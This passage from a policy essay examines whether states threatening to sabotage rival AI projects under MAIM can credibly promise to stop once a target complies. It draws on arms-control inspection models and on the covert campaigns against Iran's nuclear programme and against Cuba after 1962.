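Measures like these would lower *q* by reducing mistaken attacks on consumer services. Separate hardware can also lower *s*, if access to one set of machines doesn't give the saboteur access to the other. But labelling a data centre protects it only if the saboteur wants to avoid damaging it.

The target could lower *s* itself by protecting its permitted work. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, though their aim is to discourage conflict in general. MAIM, however, depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues favour formal understandings against fortifying large data centres, and they warn that even rumours of fortification could frighten a rival. A state that closed its forbidden project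 and then fortified its remaining data centres might therefore look as if it were preparing to cheat. If it left them exposed to reassure its rival, *s* would stay high and the state would have to rely on the rival's restraint.

### A red line that moves

Even a coercer that cares only about dangerous AI may disagree with the target about whether the danger has ended. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no event that everybody would recognise, as they would a nuclear launch. A state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI adds that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model built to be better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training ends.

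Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research by AI systems. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. Courts also apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them precisely. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments can start with an ambiguous line and clarify it in continuing talks. A reply defending the proposal, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, likewise says that red lines "can evolve over time".

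This is a reasonable answer to whether a threat can deter, since a developer that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well back from it. It is less satisfactory for a developer that has already stopped, because the same ambiguity lets the coercer decide later that the permitted work is dangerous too. Courts can use vague words partly because a neutral judge interprets them. Under MAIM, rivals make that judgment themselves, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect trouble if "any rival" thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk.

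Suppose the example changes so that the target's permitted work is worth 30, and the target sees a 50% chance that complying will lead the coercer to ban that work as well. Complying then adds an expected loss of 15. With *s* at 0.6, the target now complies only if *q* is below about 0.42, compared with 0.67 before.

Japan's dispute with the United States in 1941 is an extreme case of growing demands. The United States was restricting oil exports to force Japan to stop expanding in Asia. According to Pauly, who draws on the political scientist Dale Copeland, the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions in late August, and President Roosevelt responded on 3 September with two more conditions. When Japan was again ready to comply in November, Roosevelt made ten additional demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. Pauly accepts that coercion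 theory alone cannot explain why a militaristic government began a hopeless war, so growing demands were at most part of the reason.

A more precise red line would give the target more assurance, but it could fail to cover some of what the coercer fears. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over whether red lines are a good idea, and one remarked that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to mark. For example, a limit on the number of chips in a training run is easy to state, but better algorithms might later produce a dangerous model with fewer chips. The coercer would then want to move the line, and a target that had obeyed the old one would feel cheated. Another participant, who had worked at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible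 supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a target deciding whether to comply would value that trustworthiness.

MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor compliance more easily, and there would be less room to dispute it. But the target would lose much more by complying, because it would have to give up many harmless uses of AI.

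Both sides in this dispute mainly discuss whether the line between permitted and forbidden projects makes the threat of sabotage work. Hendrycks and Khoja's essay does not include a promise by the saboteur to stop. Neither does the critical essay by Wildeford and Delaney, who worry about verifying that the AI developer keeps its side of a bargain. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, come closer to addressing the saboteur's side. Their open research questions include what de-escalation could look like and what mechanisms might make "credible non-aggression" possible.

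Other writers on AI and security do discuss reassurance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller includes reassurance among the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects, but he means that the state building the AI reassures possible attackers. A state that has given up its project needs reassurance from the possible attackers instead.

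### Other quarrels and the fear of a secret restart

A clear and permanent red line would still leave the coercer with other reasons to attack. The two governments may also disagree over trade, territory or military power, and the target may fear the kind of entangled demands that worried South Africa and Iran. AI makes such entanglement likely because permitted work also strengthens the target. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend increasingly on how many advanced chips a country has, and predict that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. To a rival that thinks this way, a data centre that only serves businesses is still a strategic asset. Access that the saboteur gained to stop a training run could be useful again in a crisis over Taiwan.

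The coercer may also suspect that the project has not ended. An AI project is easier to restart than a demolished factory, because its owner can keep a copy of the model and reassign the staff. Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. They argue that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if rivals can detect and respond to a breakout before it is complete. If a country already has AI systems that can automate AI research, its breakout time may be very short even with few chips. It might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and Barnett and Scher think verifying the deletion would be difficult.

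When the danger seems great enough, a small suspicion can justify more sabotage. Suppose the coercer would lose 1,000 units from a successful secret restart and 10 from further sabotage, which would reliably prevent the restart. It then gains by continuing if it thinks a restart is more than 1% likely. Deniability makes this worse by keeping the coercer's losses from sabotage low. If it had to admit each attack and lost another 100 units diplomatically, for a total of 110, it would gain from more sabotage only if it thought a restart was more than 11% likely.

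A coercer that thinks ahead has a reason to stop the sabotage once the target complies, because attacks on permitted work give the target a reason to restart the forbidden project. This incentive is weaker when the coercer thinks the target will blame an accident or another country, and weaker still when it believes the target already has a secret project.

### Inspections that help the saboteur

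Inspections could reduce the coercer's suspicion. If it initially sees a 10% chance of a secret project and inspectors find nothing, its estimate falls below 1%, provided that the inspection would have caught at least 91% of such projects. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse inspections that thorough.

In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Monitoring under any bargain between them has to meet two requirements. It must be good enough that the first state would not gain by cheating (the transparency requirement). It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the bargain than use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own arms (the security requirement). A bargain is possible if some level of monitoring meets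 both requirements, but none will hold if the least monitoring that satisfies one state exposes more than the other can safely reveal.

The transparency requirement depends on how fast a cheater could succeed. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater can lose in rewards from the bargain, G is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. The model assumes that success reveals itself, so the cheater loses its reward whether it succeeds or is caught. With invented values of 20 for S, 150 for G and 5 for *k*, monitoring has to catch about 44% of unfinished efforts to deter cheating if the chance of success is 10%, and about 85% if it is 15%. A short breakout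 time in AI would therefore require very intrusive inspection.

Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in arms negotiations between the world wars. The great powers limited the number and size of their battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They could not agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which closely resembled civilian industry and manpower. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq's government later resisted inspections partly because American intelligence could use them to help overthrow it.

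The United States and the Soviet Union found a solution while negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which they gave up a class of missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

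These cases support the theory, although governments' perceptions strongly influenced how severe the conflict was. Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because they decided their generals were hiding incompetence rather than vital secrets. Vaynman has since argued in a book that domestic political changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

For AI, the information that proves compliance is also useful for sabotage. To confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, an inspector might examine its network, software, power use and the commands its engineers enter, all of which a saboteur would also want to know. Suppose that before an inspection *q* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.5. Their product is 0.35, so the target in the main example complies. The inspection reassures the coercer, which lowers *q* to 0.6, but it also shows the coercer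 how to do more damage to permitted work, which raises *s* to 0.7. The product is now 0.42, and the target does better by refusing.

Inspections can also create false alarms. Coe and Vaynman leave these out of their main model but note that frequent false alarms would make a bargain harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished. With AI, a harmless experiment that resembles automated research could easily cause a false alarm.

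Hendrycks and colleagues propose a check similar to the missile sensor, in which an AI system would examine code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. If it worked, it could end the coercer's suspicion without revealing the target's weaknesses. But the missile sensor had to recognise a known type of physical object, whereas an AI inspector would have to judge what a program was for, using a red line that the two governments might still dispute. It would also need deep access to the target's systems, so the target would have to be sure that the coercer had not tampered with it.

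## Did sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme stop when Iran made concessions?

Iran is the closest precedent for a threat to sabotage an AI project. It faced hidden attacks as well as open sanctions, and in 2015 it accepted strict limits on the nuclear programme the saboteurs had been attacking. The killings of its scientists had stopped more than three years earlier, and nobody has publicly proved that a foreign state damaged the programme while Iran was keeping the agreement. Attacks resumed after the agreement collapsed. There is no public record of anyone promising Iran that the attacks would stop.

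Four questions make it possible to compare this case with others:

1. What did the coercer demand?
2. What did the target concede, and when?
3. Who promised restraint, and in what form?
4. What hidden pressure followed?

The last question is the hardest because responsibility for hidden acts is rarely certain. In the table below, "admitted" means the responsible government has said it carried out the act. "Attributed" means officials or specialists generally blame a state that has not admitted responsibility. "Suspected" means sabotage itself is unproven.

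| Date | Act | Responsibility | Iran's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Doctored power supplies blow up | Attributed to the United States | Had resumed enrichment |
| 2009–10 | Stuxnet destroys about 1,000 centrifuges | Attributed to the United States and Israel | No agreement |
| 2010–12 | Assassins kill nuclear scientists | Attributed to Israel | No agreement |
| March 2014 | Iran reports foiled sabotage at its Arak reactor | Suspected | Keeping the interim deal |
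| October 2014 | Explosion at the Parchin military complex | Suspected | Keeping the interim deal |
| January 2018 | Agents steal Iran's nuclear archive | Admitted by Israel | Keeping the 2015 agreement |
| October 2018 | Iran reports a new version of Stuxnet | Suspected | Keeping the agreement after US withdrawal |
| July 2020 | Explosion wrecks a centrifuge workshop at Natanz | Attributed to Israel | Exceeding the agreed limits |
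| November 2020 | Gunmen or a remote-controlled gun kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Attributed to Israel | Exceeding the limits |
| April 2021 | Blackout damages centrifuges at Natanz | Attributed to Israel | Exceeding the limits, in talks |
| June 2021 | Attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj | Attributed to Israel | Exceeding the limits, in talks |
| June 2025 | Air strikes on nuclear sites | Admitted by Israel and the United States | Exceeding the limits, in talks |
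| July 2025 | Fires and explosions in several cities | Suspected | Observing a ceasefire |
| February 2026 | Strikes kill Iran's supreme leader | Admitted by Israel and the United States | In talks |
| June 2026 | Explosion in Tehran | Suspected | Had just reached a new deal |

### Hidden attacks before there was an agreement

In 2003 Iran cut back its weapons research and began talks with Britain, France and Germany. It suspended uranium enrichment during the talks. Pauly writes that Iran had no reason to expect American restraint in return, because the United States stayed out of the talks. Iran's representative at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, complained that Iran's cooperation had only brought more pressure.

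Covert sabotage continued in these years. The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* (2016) describes an American sabotage programme that began under President Clinton and escalated over the next 15 years. The CIA recruited black-market insiders, who sold Iran faulty equipment. In 2006 power supplies for Iran's centrifuges blew up because American agents had tampered with them before delivery. Iran had resumed enrichment by then, so this attack did not target a complying state.

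The fast16 malware, from 2005, is harder to classify. If specialists are right that it falsified Iranian simulations of nuclear detonations, it sabotaged Iran's programme after the 2003 concession, but it would have damaged weapons work that Iran had secretly continued. Pauly notes that the IAEA later found evidence that Iran had modelled a nuclear device on computers between 2005 and 2009. The saboteur could have seen the malware as a response to cheating, and Iran could have seen it as proof that concessions brought no relief.

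President Obama tried a friendlier approach in 2009. In March he recorded a video message for the Iranian new year. He also wrote two letters to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing direct talks in one of them. Colin Kahl, a former Obama official, told Pauly that the aim was to convince Iran that the United States did not want to overthrow its government. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, reports that Israel's president, Shimon Peres, released a video urging Iranians to topple their leaders hours after Obama's appeared.

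Obama was also accelerating the cyberattacks on Natanz that President George W. Bush had authorised. By late 2009 the Stuxnet worm was damaging centrifuges there. Iran had conceded nothing and Obama had not promised to stop sabotage, so the attacks broke no agreement. But once specialists identified the worm in 2010, Iran's leaders could see that the sabotage had continued while Obama was sending friendly messages, which gave them good reason to discount later ones.

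Most of the killings of nuclear scientists took place between 2010 and January 2012. CBS News' *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists* (2014) counts at least five deaths, most from bombs planted on the victims' cars. Its reporter, Dan Raviv, attributes them to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and says Israel has never acknowledged them. The killings were meant to slow the programme and discourage educated Iranians from joining it.

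The killings therefore damaged the state's programme and also coerced individuals. A young physicist could avoid the danger by taking a different job, and the killers had no reason to pursue him there. Iran's government, however, could not be sure that closing a laboratory would protect people who already knew how to design a weapon.

### The attacks eased before Iran conceded

The last killing in this series came in January 2012. American and Iranian officials first met secretly in Oman that summer, and Iran accepted temporary limits on its programme in November 2013. The killings stopped almost two years before the first concession, so the concession did not cause them to stop.

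American pressure may have been part of the reason the killings stopped. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, publicly denounced them without naming Israel. People close to Israel's intelligence agencies told Raviv that they had felt pressure from the Obama administration, "more than a hint", to end the killings. CBS News also reports that the Mossad had its own reason to stop, because it feared that Iran would capture and hang its best agents. Iran could see that the killings had ended, but it could not tell whether Washington had restrained Israel or the Mossad was waiting for a safer opportunity.

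Such a pause can help negotiations even if nobody explains it. An Iranian official who favoured talks could at least argue that the other side had become less violent. But because the pause came before Iran complied, it could not show what would happen after a concession.

Iran largely kept the interim deal of November 2013 and then the final agreement of July 2015. There is no public proof that a foreign state sabotaged its nuclear facilities between the interim deal and the American withdrawal in May 2018. In March 2014 an Iranian security official said Iran had foiled several attempts at industrial sabotage, including one at the Arak reactor. In October 2014 an explosion killed two people at Parchin, a military complex where the IAEA suspected past weapons research. No foreign state has been publicly proven responsible for either event, and the explosion may have been an accident, since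 Parchin handles explosives.

Spying certainly continued. CBS News reported that after the interim deal, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, ordered the Mossad to focus on looking for evidence that Iran was cheating. In June 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that spyware called Duqu 2.0 had infected places connected with the nuclear talks. An earlier version of Duqu shared much of its design with Stuxnet, so an Iranian investigator could easily have mistaken Duqu 2.0 for a new attack.

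The clearest hostile operation while Iran was complying with the nuclear agreement was Mossad's theft of files on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. On the night of 31 January 2018, agents broke into a warehouse on the outskirts of Tehran, cut open safes and took about 55,000 pages and 163 discs. Pauly reports the Israeli estimate that this was about a fifth of the files there. Netanyahu announced the theft that April, used the documents to accuse Iran of deceit and demanded an end to the agreement.

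The raid destroyed no nuclear equipment, so it is not a case of sabotage after compliance. But it showed that Israel still had agents who could enter a secret site in Tehran and escape. It also hurt Iran, because Netanyahu used the stolen files to argue against the agreement that protected Iran from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the agreement the following month, though he had promised to do so long before he could have known about the archive.

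### What the agreement offered on sabotage

The 2015 agreement mentions sabotage in a section on technical cooperation. *Annex III*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that the other parties "are prepared to cooperate" with Iran through training and workshops to strengthen its ability to respond to nuclear security threats, "including sabotage". No party promises in the annex to refrain from attacking. The main text commits the parties to avoid actions that would undermine the agreement. This commitment might cover sabotage but does not name it. Israel was not a party to the agreement and had made no commitment.

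At a Senate hearing in July 2015, Senator Marco Rubio asked whether this clause obliged the United States to help Iran resist an Israeli cyberattack. The Jewish Press (2015) reports that Secretary of State John Kerry said it did not, and that Washington would be "fully coordinated with Israel". The Algemeiner's *Rubio Asks Kerry* (2015) quotes him as seeing no way the two countries would be in conflict over "what we might want to do there". Washington Free Beacon's *Kerry Admits U.S. Will Help Protect Iran's Nuclear Program From Sabotage* reports that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said the clause referred to matters such as physical security, and that he spoke of the options the United States and its allies would keep.

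Kerry and Moniz were trying to reassure senators and Israel, both of whom could endanger the deal, but Iran could hear them too. An answer that left open the possibility of future sabotage made the agreement easier to defend in Congress, but gave Iran less reason to believe that compliance would protect its facilities. A clear promise not to sabotage them would have had the opposite effect. According to The Jewish Press's paraphrase, Israel's infrastructure minister, Yuval Steinitz, found even the offer of training "strange and disturbing".

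Jake Sullivan, who helped open the secret talks, told Pauly that the Iranians wanted an American promise not to attack, and he believed they wanted it to cover Israeli attacks too. The final agreement contained no such guarantee. The United States promised relief from named sanctions, but nobody publicly promised that sabotage would stop. A secret promise is possible, but no released document or published interview establishes one.

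### Could Washington restrain Israel?

Israel could have spoiled a deal by attacking Iran after the United States had agreed not to. Pauly describes a serious American effort to prevent Israeli air strikes. Several times between 2010 and 2012, Israel considered striking. Pauly thinks it came closest in 2010, while The New York Times cites a memoir by Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister at the time, that points to 2012.

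The United States had unusual influence over Israel's decision whether to attack, because Israel lacked enough refuelling aircraft and bombs heavy enough to destroy Iran's deepest facilities. Under a policy Kahl called "big hugs, little punches", Washington refused to supply them but showed Israel its own strike plans and its 30,000-pound bomb, so that Israeli leaders would be more willing to leave the job to the United States. Senior American officials visited Israel so often that an attack would probably have coincided with a visit and exposed the visitor to retaliation. American intelligence also watched Israeli air bases, especially on moonless nights.

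By the autumn of 2012, reports of an imminent strike had faded. Pauly argues that Iran then had more reason to believe that Washington could deliver military restraint, and notes that Iran came to negotiations ready to concede only after the danger of an Israeli strike had passed. The timing is suggestive, but Europe's oil embargo and banking restrictions also began in 2012 and may also have pushed Iran to concede. Israel's own military and intelligence chiefs had opposed a strike too, so American pressure was not the only restraint on Netanyahu.

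The American officials Pauly interviewed thought that Iran barely distinguished between the United States and Israel. Kahl said that Iranian leaders assumed Israel would attack only with American permission. Sullivan thought the belief that Israel was an American pawn was entirely wrong but had helped American diplomacy. If Iran believed that Washington controlled Israel, it could treat an American assurance as covering both countries.

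If Israel had acted alone, that belief would have led Iran to blame the United States for an attack it had not approved and might have tried to stop. Such blame was more plausible because the United States and Israel had worked together on the Stuxnet sabotage. These are also American accounts of what Iranians believed.

The methods that restrained air strikes would have been much less effective against sabotage. Planting a bomb on a car does not require refuelling aircraft, and satellites cannot monitor a recruited engineer as they can an air base. The United States could ask Israel to stop and threaten to withhold help, but it would have struggled to check whether Israel had complied. Reports of American pressure over the killings suggest that the United States tried to restrain them, but do not show that it asked Israel to give up cyberattacks or equipment sabotage, which it had used itself.

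### Why Iran may have conceded without a promise

Iran conceded without an assurance about sabotage, which is the strongest evidence that such an assurance isn't needed. The New York Times reported in January 2016 that many of Obama's aides believed covert sabotage had played a critical role in persuading Iran to accept the nuclear agreement. If they were right, a state can sabotage a programme for years without admitting or renouncing it, and still help to obtain a major concession.

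However, Iran was facing two punishments at once, and it could expect the agreement to relieve the larger one. Suppose Iran valued its unrestricted programme at 40 and, on the same scale, put the harm from sanctions at 90 and the harm from sabotage at 10. If it refused the agreement, it expected both punishments with a probability of 0.8. If it accepted, it thought the chance of continued sanctions would fall to 0.2, but it expected just as much sabotage as before.

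Sabotage then makes no difference to Iran's choice, because it is equally likely either way. The prospect of avoiding sanctions is enough to make Iran comply. Complying lowers the chance of sanctions from 0.8 to 0.2, which is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 to Iran, more than the 40 it gives up. If the harm from sabotage were 90 and the harm from sanctions only 10, the same reduction would be worth 6, and Iran would refuse. MAIM is closer to this second case, because sabotage would be the main punishment and the target could not rely on a separate promise about sanctions to make compliance worthwhile.

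Sabotage could still have influenced Iran by undermining its confidence in the programme, as Vićić and colleagues suggest. If Iran had valued the programme at 60, sanctions relief worth 54 would not have been enough. Repeated breakdowns and evidence of foreign penetration might have lowered that value to 40, and Iran would then have accepted the same offer even without believing that the sabotage would end.

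The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. The New York Times reports that the covert operations convinced Iranian elites that foreigners had penetrated their programme and recruited people inside it. A secret route to a bomb was worth less if the Americans were likely to notice it. Stuxnet may also have reduced Iran's fear that inspections would reveal too much, because a worm written for the exact equipment at Natanz showed that the Americans already knew a great deal.

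Sabotage may have mattered less than the aides believed. Stuxnet probably delayed the programme by only about a year, and Iran's stock of centrifuges and enriched uranium kept growing while the sanctions tightened. Officials who had run or approved a secret programme may also have been inclined to give it credit. The newspaper supports the aides' view by noting that economic pressure had failed to disarm North Korea. That comparison is weak because North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons and had a much less open economy.

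Kunal Singh, in an article for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research organisation, doubts that a promise to spare a state that gives up its weapons programme can be credible. He argues that a state often seeks a bomb because it feels vulnerable to attack, and that it remains vulnerable if it gives the bomb up. This explains why Iran would want protection from more than sanctions. Iran still made a concession in 2015, so this vulnerability does not always prevent one, although Iran kept its knowledge and a limited enrichment programme in case the bargain failed.

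### Sabotage after the agreement collapsed

Iran kept to the agreed limits for about a year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018, while the remaining parties tried to preserve some of the deal's economic benefits for Iran. In October 2018 an Iranian civil defence official said that Iran had discovered a new version of Stuxnet, but he gave no evidence that outsiders could check. This is the table's only reported cyber-sabotage attempt from that year, and it remains unproven.

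The better-documented attacks came after Iran began gradually exceeding the limits in 2019. In July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. In November an ambush killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's past weapons programme. Netanyahu had singled him out two years earlier when presenting the stolen archive. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks, and outside officials and specialists generally agreed, but Israel did not formally accept responsibility.

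Iran was already breaking the nuclear limits when these attacks took place, so they did not punish compliance in the narrow sense. In Iran's view, however, it had complied and expanded its programme only after the United States reimposed sanctions. A coercer and its target can therefore disagree about who broke the bargain even if they agree on every date.

Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required the government to enrich uranium to 20% and restrict inspections if sanctions relief did not arrive. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and ended some of the IAEA's additional access in February. The killing helped those in Tehran who wanted to retaliate, but it was not the only cause, since sanctions remained in place and the law had already been drafted.

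In April 2021 the Biden administration and Iran began indirect talks in Vienna on reviving the agreement. Less than a week later a blackout damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, and the White House said the United States was not involved. Iran then announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than it had ever gone. The talks continued, but the American negotiators had to persuade Iran that they wanted a deal while an American ally appeared to be attacking its nuclear programme.

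When the blackout happened, the United States wanted Iran to return to the old limits, and Iran had not yet agreed to do so. Nobody is known to have promised to suspend sabotage during the talks, but the blackout still gave Iran more reason to doubt any future American promise that depended on Israel. Iran's main reported demand was a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again, but that guarantee alone would not have prevented another blackout.

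Another attack in June 2021 hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and damaged some of the IAEA's cameras. Iran removed the cameras and said that saboteurs might have used them to plan the attack. The agency rejected this, but Iran did not agree to replacements until December. The attack may have delayed Iran's centrifuge production, but it also left inspectors unable to see how many centrifuge parts Iran was making.

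### Wars, ceasefires and missing inspectors

In June 2025 the covert campaign gave way to open war. Israel attacked Iran shortly before a planned sixth round of nuclear talks with the United States, and American bombers struck nuclear sites nine days later. Israel announced that it had killed nuclear scientists, which it had refused to acknowledge doing in the earlier campaign. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June. The next day the Mossad released a video in which its director said that the agency would remain active in Iran, which gave Iran reason to expect more covert operations.

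Fires and explosions then occurred in several Iranian cities during July. Officials publicly blamed gas leaks and other accidents for many of them, while some privately suspected Israel. Both explanations are plausible, because Iran has ageing gas pipes and refineries and had just fought Israel, which had many agents in the country. Without evidence about what caused individual incidents, the number of incidents does not show that sabotage continued.

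The ceasefire lasted until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei. American and Iranian officials had been negotiating earlier that month. In June the two governments announced another deal, which gave them 60 days to negotiate final terms. An explosion shook Tehran a day after the announcement. Al Bawaba's *Iranians accuse Mossad* (2026) reports that Iranians blamed Israel's intelligence service, but the cause remains unproven. Open fighting resumed in July, before the 60 days had passed, so the deal offers almost no evidence about whether hidden pressure would have stopped after Iran completed a nuclear concession.

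By November 2026 the dispute over assurances had become one over who should move first. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report in which Iran refused to discuss the return of inspectors while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, but said it was firmly committed to resuming full inspections once conditions allowed. The IAEA had not reached the bombed sites since June 2025 and could not verify what had happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The agency's director general said that could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and decided to build them.

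Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet. Both positions have some logic, since without inspections Western governments cannot tell whether Iran is secretly rebuilding, and Iran cannot be confident that inspections will not help its enemies choose targets.

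Associated Press also reports that Iran told the IAEA it was worried about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and that it stressed that inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. The dispute extends to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the agency shortly before the 2025 war. Inspectors cancelled a visit planned for the day the attacks began, and by November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

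## What happened elsewhere when hidden pressure outlasted a concession?

Nobody publicly promised Iran that the sabotage would stop, so its case can't show what happens after such a promise. Cuba after the missile crisis of 1962, Iraq in the 1990s and South Korea after 2016 are closer examples. In each case, a stronger state got at least part of what it wanted, offered some assurance in return, and kept up pressure that it hid or denied. The table covers the same four questions as for Iran.

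| | Cuba, 1962–65 | Iraq, 1991–98 | South Korea, 2016 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | Remove Soviet nuclear missiles | Give up weapons of mass destruction | Do not host an American missile defence system |
| **Concession** | Moscow withdrew the missiles | Iraq secretly destroyed most of its weapons and later disclosed more | Seoul kept the system but disclaimed any plan to expand it |
| **Promise** | A conditional American pledge not to invade | A United Nations resolution that tied the end of sanctions to disarmament | A joint statement with China about restoring normal exchanges |
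| **Hidden pressure afterwards** | Exile raids and CIA sabotage | Coup plots and spying through inspectors | Undeclared limits on tourism, entertainment and retail |

### Cuba: a pledge not to invade

In November 1961 President Kennedy set up Operation Mongoose, a covert programme to overthrow Fidel Castro's communist government in Cuba. The National Security Archive (2019), an American institute that publishes declassified documents, recounts that the CIA already wanted even minor sabotage to look like the work of people inside Cuba. The programme achieved little at first. By July 1962 the CIA had aborted 19 sea missions, and Cuban exiles had initiated what sabotage there was.

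In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded that the missiles be removed, and the crisis ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly argues that Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba mattered more than his secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Historians working in Russian archives found that Khrushchev had been preparing to settle for the pledge alone. The United States withdrew the missiles from Turkey within about six months, though its officials refused to acknowledge the trade for 25 years. A secret promise can therefore be reliable, at least when the other side can check that it was kept.

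The wording of the pledge changed over three days, according to letters published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. On 26 October Khrushchev asked the United States not to invade Cuba and not to support any force that intended to. The next day he proposed a broader declaration, under which the United States would also stay out of Cuba's internal affairs and restrain anyone planning aggression from American soil. Kennedy's reply offered only "assurances against an invasion of Cuba", to be given once the United Nations had arranged to verify the missiles' removal. When Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, he described the offer as a promise of "no attack, no invasion".

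A small raid on a sugar mill is an attack but not an invasion, so Khrushchev could say that the bargain ruled it out and Kennedy could disagree. Kennedy's reading fits his own letter better, and he told the officials in charge of covert operations that the pledge still allowed such operations. Khrushchev's broader wording would probably have covered sabotage without requiring Kennedy to admit to any.

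The pledge was also conditional, and Castro would not let United Nations inspectors into Cuba. In December Khrushchev asked Kennedy to register the commitments with the United Nations. Kennedy answered that he still needed assurances that the weapons were gone for good and that Cuba would not attack its neighbours. Henry Kissinger told President Nixon in 1970 that the understanding "was never formally buttoned down". Khrushchev had pointed out at the time that anyone could see the missiles leave, but the United States could only show its restraint over years.

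### What became of Mongoose

On 26 October 1962 the Special Group (Augmented), the committee that oversaw Mongoose, suspended the dispatch of agent teams, but some had already left. A raid on the Matahambre copper mine, which the CIA had earlier postponed, went ahead during the crisis after a series of missed signals, and the agency never recovered the commandos. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had pushed harder for Mongoose than almost anyone, but he now demanded that it stop. By 30 October the president had ordered the CIA to abandon its missions and restrain exile groups it did not directly control.

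It is uncertain whether American saboteurs still struck in November. A chronology in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Missile Crisis (4)* reports that a six-man CIA team blew up a Cuban factory on 8 November, but the CIA's own memoranda describe a halt. In *Paper by George B. McManus, November 5*, an agency official wrote that its Cuba unit remained at a stand-down. In December, Richard Helms, who ran covert operations, dated the stand-down from 26 October and didn't mention a later attack. Both accounts could be true if the team had landed before the order. In that case, Cuba would have suffered sabotage 11 days after the bargain, even though the US government had already ordered a halt.

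McManus said that Mongoose had "died" when Kennedy accepted Khrushchev's terms. But he advised the CIA to keep the unit and absorb it into the agency's normal structure through "an unpublicized receivership and reorganization" rather than a bankruptcy, which he said would have to be announced. Over the next few months, the programme lost its name and its special committee but kept many of its people and boats.

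Two teams of agents also stayed in Cuba. In his 7 December memorandum, *Operation MONGOOSE* (1962), Helms asked permission to send them new people, radios and arms. One team, code-named Cobra, had about 20 subagents and several hundred members or contacts, and had already received 2,000 pounds of arms and explosives. The White House approved the request within a week.

Helms justified the request mainly by citing the intelligence the teams supplied. Cobra had reported on Soviet missile sites before the crisis and then watched for signs that the Soviets were dismantling them. But the CIA had trained both teams for resistance as well as spying, so the agents who helped check Moscow's compliance could also have resumed the attacks. A government might likewise keep its hackers' access to an AI developer to confirm that a forbidden project had ended.

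### The exile raids of 1963

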